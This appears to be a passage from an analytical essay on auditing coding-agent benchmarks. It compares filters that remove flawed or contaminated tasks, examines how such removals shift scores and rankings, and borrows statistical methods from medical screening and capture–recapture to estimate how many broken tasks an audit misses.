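Wang and colleagues report that removing the tasks flagged by Auto Benchmark Audit raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These figures appear to be percentage points and to come from removing every task with a major or minor issue. When they removed only tasks with major issues, the 15 leading agents gained about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

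The number of tasks removed can be inferred from the leaderboards before and after removal. The scores fit the removal of about 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 36 of them with major issues, and 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 16 of them with major issues.

Sonar's agent, one of the top two on SWE-bench Verified, had passed 396 tasks and failed 104. The removals eliminated about two-thirds of its failures and about a tenth of its passes. Strict graders on many of the flagged tasks would produce this pattern, but so would an auditor that marks a task as broken whenever an agent fails it.

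Minor issues are a more doubtful reason to remove a task, since a competent developer can work around them. Removing tasks with only minor issues accounts for more than half of the score gain on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that minor issues matter, but scores would also rise if the auditor had flagged harder tasks. Removing tasks that are vague but solvable has the same effect as the mistakes that raised the hypothetical agent's score to 94.1%.

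Major issues rarely made a Terminal-Bench task impossible, even though expertise isn't supposed to be enough to overcome them. If each agent ran each task five times, which fits the published scores, the leading agent (Codex with GPT-5.5) passed about 58% of its runs on the 16 tasks with major issues. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests, lucky guesses or memory of the task, but others probably came from tasks that a good agent could work out.

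The removals also changed the rankings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex rose from seventh place to second, and ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to fifth. ForgeCode had passed about 68% of its runs on the 28 removed tasks, and Droid about 51%. The new order is better if those tasks were unfair, but if they were only vague, removing them also removed evidence that ForgeCode is better at working out what a vague instruction means.

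### Does the auditor blame the task when the agent fails?

Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that a trajectory audit flags more tasks than a static audit only because its auditor can see which ones the agent failed. The auditor's files do include the test results, and its instructions are to consider whether "failures (or even passes)" reveal a fault in the benchmark.

In an appendix, they sort each benchmark's tasks into four groups by whether the agent passed and whether the auditor reported a major issue. If the objection were right, they argue, the extra flags from the trajectory audit should all fall on failed tasks. On most of the benchmarks they compared, the trajectory audit flagged about as many passed tasks as the static audit did, or more. They conclude that the extra flags are not concentrated only in failed tasks.

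That rules out only the most extreme version of the objection. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks. The static audit flags 20 passed and 20 failed tasks, while the trajectory audit flags 24 passed and 60 failed tasks.

| | Passed tasks flagged | Failed tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static audit | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Trajectory audit | 24 of 400 (6%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Of the 44 extra flags that the trajectory audit raises over the static audit, 40 are on failed tasks. The objection would still fail by this test, because the trajectory audit also flags more passed tasks. The published scores suggest a similar imbalance in the real audit. The Sonar agent failed about 30 of the 36 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the audit rated as having major issues, but only 21% of the whole benchmark. This is only indirect evidence, because the auditor may not have read that agent's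 runs.

Flags concentrated on failed tasks don't prove bias either, because agents should fail tasks with strict graders more often. The test for bias is whether the flags on failed tasks are correct. The human check of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence than the appendix, since the reviewers fully agreed with 23 of them, which suggests that most of the 36 removals were justified. But the check doesn't separate passed tasks from failed ones or cover the minor findings, which make up most of the removals.

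A direct test would be to repeat the audit with the results hidden, or with passes and failures swapped, and count how many verdicts change. A static audit of all 500 tasks costs about $210 at Wang and colleagues' average of 42 cents per task. Repeating the audit with transcripts would be affordable even at several times that price.

### BenchChecker's removals

BenchChecker, the contamination check by Wu and colleagues, removes tasks whose fix was probably in a model's training data. It cut SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks to 174 for most of the leading models and to 149 for GPT-5. All ten leading agents scored lower on the remaining tasks, by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original scores. This doesn't contradict the Auto Benchmark Audit results on the same benchmark, because the two methods remove different kinds of tasks.

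Two agents appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the filters directly.

| Tasks removed from SWE-bench Verified | Tasks left | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Major issues | 464 | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| Major or minor issues | About 400 | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Fix probably in the training data | 174 | 74.7% | 70.1% |

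The same TRAE runs therefore score anywhere from 74.7% to 90.3%. Neither study corrects for the problem the other addresses. A task can be both unfair and contaminated, and an agent that passes such a task may have remembered the requirement the issue text leaves out.

Part of the drop under BenchChecker comes from a harder mix of tasks. Tasks that should take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the 174 tasks. If TRAE had kept its original pass rate at each level of difficulty, the new mix would have lowered its score from 78.8% to 76.3%. That leaves 1.6 points of its 4.1-point drop that memorisation could explain. By the same calculation, the harder mix explains about 3 points of the 8-point drop for the lowest-ranked of the ten agents.

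BenchChecker has the advantage that its criteria for removing tasks don't depend on whether an agent passed. But it removes many sound tasks, because a model that has seen a fix can't always use it. All ten leading agents failed 30 of the tasks it classed as contaminated, most often because they couldn't find the faulty code.

Small test sets also make scores less certain. At a score of about 75%, the standard error is 1.9 points on 500 tasks and 3.3 points on 174. A gap of three or four points between two agents on the smaller set could easily be due to chance.

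### Ways to reduce the bias

Repairing a broken task and rerunning the agents, unlike deleting the task, doesn't require assuming that they would have done as well on it as on the rest of the benchmark. On one of the hardware design benchmarks in *RTL-BenchMT*, deleting the 11 flawed tasks that every model had failed would have raised the best score from 76.9% to 83.3%. Repairing the flawed tasks raised Claude 3.7's score by at most 1.3 points on any of the benchmarks. However, repair requires rerunning every agent, and a careless repair can give away part of the answer or make the grader lenient.

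If a task can't be repaired, the reason for deleting it should be a documented defect, such as a requirement that appears in the tests but not in the instruction, and not just repeated failures. The Auto Benchmark Audit rubric follows this principle and assigns a severity of 0 to a clear but very hard task. The rule works only if the documented defects are real, and weaker models are good at inventing plausible ones for tasks that an agent simply failed. The rule also can't correct for the choice of tasks to audit. In the invented example, the flawless audit of failures could have documented all 10 defects and would still have reported 88.9%.

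Hiding the results from the auditor helps keep it from inventing defects. Cursor did this when its auditor looked for agents that had retrieved published fixes. Hiding results is harder when the auditor is checking whether a grader is too strict, because it often needs the grader's log to see which assertion rejected the work. The transcript may also reveal the result, for example if it ends with the agent reporting that its program doesn't run. A compromise is to have the auditor record a verdict from the task files alone, then show it the transcripts and results, and have a person check every verdict that changes.

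Auditors can also check passes as carefully as failures. This is expensive when agents pass most tasks. The invented agent, for example, has 80 passes, four for every failure, and only 5 of them are undeserved. Weak tests are also hard to find by reading, because they often look sound until someone submits wrong work to them. If auditors can't afford to check everything, checking the same share of passes and failures at least keeps random mistakes from pushing the score in one direction.

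Whatever filter they use, evaluators should publish scores on the full and the reduced benchmark, as Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do, along with the list of removed tasks. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that helped to filter it. An evaluator who removes failed tasks can apply the same advice by repeating the removal with flags from each model's runs in turn. If the order of two models depends on whose failures the auditor read, the benchmark can't rank them. However, readers still have to decide which of the two published scores to believe, and a developer advertising a model has a reason to quote the higher one.

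## How much human review does triage save, and how can its misses be counted?

Reviewers' time is the main expense in finding broken tasks. Triage saves much of that time, but any defects it doesn't flag stay in the benchmark. Auditors can estimate how many remain by reading a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

### What each check costs

According to jonathanpgabor, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task before release, or 267 hours for all 89 tasks. Wang and colleagues estimated the cost of using a model instead by running ten audits on each of six benchmarks. A static audit cost an average of 64 cents per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 80 cents on OSWorld-Verified, and 40 cents on MMMU-Pro, whose picture questions took the auditor about half as many steps. Tu and colleagues report that BenchGuard's single call cost between 1 and 12 cents per task,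 depending on the model.

| Check | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| One model, one call (BenchGuard) | $0.01 to $0.12 |
| Five models, one call each (BenchGuard) | $0.29 |
| One agent reading the task's files (Auto Benchmark Audit) | $0.40 to $0.80 |
| 25 new agent runs | about $46 |
| One person for three hours, at an assumed $100 an hour | $300 |

The figure for agent runs assumes five agents with five runs each, at $1.84 per run, the average that Kapoor and colleagues paid for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Run statistics are therefore cheap only if the runs already exist. A model audit costs 64 cents, the same as 23 seconds of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, so it hardly affects the total. The saving depends on how many tasks people still have to read.

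### Hours saved and defects left behind

Buchanan and colleagues' automated review flagged 35 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. At three hours per task, reading only those 35 takes 105 hours and saves 162 hours (61%) compared with reading all 89, but it misses 8 of the 28 tasks that needed repair.

In OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Reviewing all 731 tasks this way would have taken 3,655, so the filter saved 61% of the reviews there too. In the earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. That took at least 828 reviews, compared with at least 3,000 for the whole benchmark. OpenAI doesn't say how long a review took.

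The number of tasks that people read equals the number of broken tasks times recall, divided by precision. The table applies this formula to an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, 100 of them broken, assuming that each task takes three hours to review and that reviewers recognise every defect they see. Reviewing all 500 tasks would take 1,500 hours.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Tasks read | Hours saved | Broken tasks left |
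|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 80% | 50 | 1,350 | 60 |
| Medium | 70% | 50% | 140 | 1,080 | 30 |
| Loose | 90% | 30% | 300 | 600 | 10 |

As review expands, each additional broken task takes more hours to find. Moving from the strict filter to the medium one adds 270 hours of review and finds 30 more broken tasks, or 9 hours for each. The loose filter finds another 20 at 24 hours each, and reading the last 200 tasks finds the final 10 at 60 hours each.

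Checking a single complaint probably takes less than three hours, since Tu and colleagues sorted 272 mostly weak findings in under an hour. But a reviewer who checks only the complaint may miss a second fault in the same task.

### Why flagged tasks can't reveal recall

Reading the flagged tasks is enough to measure precision, but recall also depends on how many broken tasks the filter missed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers judged 249 tasks broken, and OpenAI reports no review of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The filter's recall is 100% if none of those 445 tasks is broken, 85% if 10% are, and 65% if 30% are, and the published results don't rule out any of these cases.

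Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually go on to have a biopsy, while few of the others do, so the study records most of the cases the test catches and few of those it misses. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, call the resulting error partial verification bias. The screening test corresponds to automated flagging, the biopsy to human review, and the test's sensitivity to recall.

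Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It weights each checked case by the inverse of its chance of being checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 (75%) | 40 (10%) |
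| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Weight of each cancer found | 1/0.75 = 1.33 | 1/0.10 = 10 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had biopsies, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. After weighting, it catches 67 of 117, or 57%. The result changes so much because each of the five cancers in patients with normal scans represents ten patients.

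The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to do a biopsy was unrelated to whether the patient had cancer. An audit would break this assumption if reviewers read only the unflagged tasks that users had complained about. Those tasks are more likely to be broken than other unflagged tasks, so the weighting would overstate the number of misses. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of the method that accounts for other information that influenced which cases were verified. For example, if reviewers prefer tasks that agents rarely solve, the auditor can calculate separate weights for rarely solved and often solved tasks.

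The method also works with more than one auditor. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives each combination of two test results its own weight, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three tests. With two auditor models, the groups would be tasks that both flagged, only one flagged, and neither flagged.

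### Reading a random sample of the unflagged tasks

Choosing which unflagged tasks to review at random makes the assumption true by design. Suppose OpenAI had drawn 60 of the 445 at random and the engineers had found no defects. The formula for a run of failures would give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%, on the share of broken tasks, which is about 22 of the 445. The filter's recall would then be at least 249/271, or 92%. With five engineers per task, the sample would have added 300 reviews to the 1,430 (21% more).

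The table shows what other results would imply. Each defect in the sample represents 445/60, or about 7.4, unflagged tasks.

| Defects found in the 60 | Estimated broken tasks among the 445 | 95% upper bound | Estimated recall | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 7 | 34 | 97% | 88% |
| 3 | 22 | 55 | 92% | 82% |
| 6 | 45 | 84 | 85% | 75% |

The estimate alone is misleading when the sample contains few defects. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% with five cancers found among the 40 patients with normal scans, but it would be 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They describe a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. An auditor who finds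 no defects in the sample should therefore report the upper bound and not claim perfect recall.

Sampling the unflagged tasks is least useful for a small benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues' review of Terminal-Bench 2.0 correctly flagged 20 tasks and left 54 unflagged. If reviewers read ten of the 54, finding one defect instead of none would lower the estimated recall from 100% to 79%. Reading all 54 would take 162 hours, but it may be the only way to get a useful estimate.

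The bound also covers only defects that reviewers recognise. If they recognise 70% of the defects in the tasks they read, a clean sample of 60 limits the true share of defective tasks to about 7% (31 tasks) instead of 4.9% (22 tasks).

Harbor-Index appears to be the only agent benchmark with a published audit that reports a random human check of unflagged tasks. Its reviewers read 20 such tasks and found three defects that their automated auditor had missed. If the defects were in separate tasks, 15% of the tasks they read were broken (95% interval 3% to 38%), and the auditor's recall was 80% (52% to 96%). Northcutt and colleagues did something similar for ImageNet on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues hand-checked only what their auditor had reported.

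### Estimating misses from two auditors' overlap

Capture–recapture can estimate how many defects an audit missed. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose auditor A finds 40 defects and auditor B finds 30, all confirmed by people, with 20 in common. B found half of A's defects. If B also found half of all the defects, the total is 60, which is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (40 × 30/20). Together the auditors found 50 different defects, so about 10 remain unfound.

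Wang and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 allow a rough estimate of this kind. The audit found 14 of the maintainers' 21 issues and another 8 that people confirmed on other tasks, 22 in all. The formula gives 21 × 22/14, or 33 issues. Together, the maintainers and the audit found 29, leaving 4 not yet found. If the audit's 10 unmatched findings on the repaired tasks are also real, the estimate rises to 48 issues, with 9 not yet found.

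The formula assumes that the auditors' findings are independent. If some defects are easy for both auditors to find and others are hard for both, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy defects and 50 hard ones, and each auditor finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each auditor finds 45 defects, and about 32.5 are found by both. The formula gives a total of 62, which implies that about 5 defects are still unfound, when the real number is about 42. Two language models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same defects. A person and a model are a better pair, unless the person also relies on models, as the Terminal-Bench maintainers partly did.

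Using several auditors provides a partial check. The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of the number of missed items that uses only the number found by exactly one auditor (f₁) and by exactly two (f₂):

missed ≈ f₁²/(2f₂)

In Tu and colleagues' test on BIXBench, 5 of the experts' 24 issues matched a finding from exactly one of the five models, 4 matched findings from exactly two, and 11 matched findings from three or more. The formula estimates that the models missed 25/8, or about 3, issues, which is close to the 4 they actually missed. However, this tests the formula only on issues that experts had noticed, not on defects that both the experts and the models overlooked.

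The two-auditor estimate can also be far too high. Applying the formula to the unconfirmed flags of SPICE and PAIChecker, which look for different faults, would imply that 515 of the 644 tasks both examined are broken. Capture–recapture needs confirmed defects and auditors that look for the same kinds of fault. No published audit of an agent benchmark appears to include a capture–recapture estimate.

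Another way to count misses is to plant known defects and see how many the auditor finds. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this with records of agents' work, not benchmark tasks. When a record contained two planted rule violations, the models reported exactly one in 62% to 100% of cases and both in at most 33%. A recall figure measured with one planted defect per task may therefore be too high for tasks with several. This method also measures recall only for the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

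### A queue for reviewers

People should first review tasks that fail a mechanical check. If the reference solution fails its own grader, or an empty run passes a task that requires action, the task or setup almost certainly has a fault, and the reviewer only has to find it. Next come tasks with two different kinds of signal, such as no passes from any strong agent and an auditor's report that the instruction omits a requirement. Tasks with one signal follow, starting with those whose signal has been right most often. Flags for lenient graders should go in the same queue as flags for strict ones, because reviewing only failures inflates scores.

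Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones without labels to tell them apart. They can record their own verdict before seeing any complaint from the auditor, as OpenAI's engineers did. The table shows a queue for an invented benchmark of 500 tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Tasks read | Broken tasks found | Weight | Estimated broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
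| Failed a mechanical check or had two signals | 40 | 40 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| One signal | 100 | 100 | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Unflagged, rarely solved | 60 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Unflagged, often solved | 300 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

At three hours per task, people read 200 tasks in 600 hours and save 900 hours compared with reading every task. They sample rarely solved tasks at a higher rate because defects are more likely there. The flags caught 80 of an estimated 96 broken tasks, a recall of 83%. Without weights to correct for the uneven sampling, recall would appear to be 95% (80 of 84). The estimate is sensitive to the single defect found among the often solved tasks. Recall would be 93% if reviewers had found none there and 75% if they had found two.

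After people repair or remove the 84 broken tasks they found, the evaluator can release the rest of the benchmark, including the 300 tasks that nobody read. About 12 of those 300 are probably broken, and the evaluator should publish that estimate with its upper bound. If 12 is too many, the evaluator can loosen the filter, read the newly flagged tasks, and draw a new sample from those still unflagged. Periodically rerunning the reference solutions will catch many of the tasks that break after release, and reviewers need to look only at tasks whose reference solutions fail.
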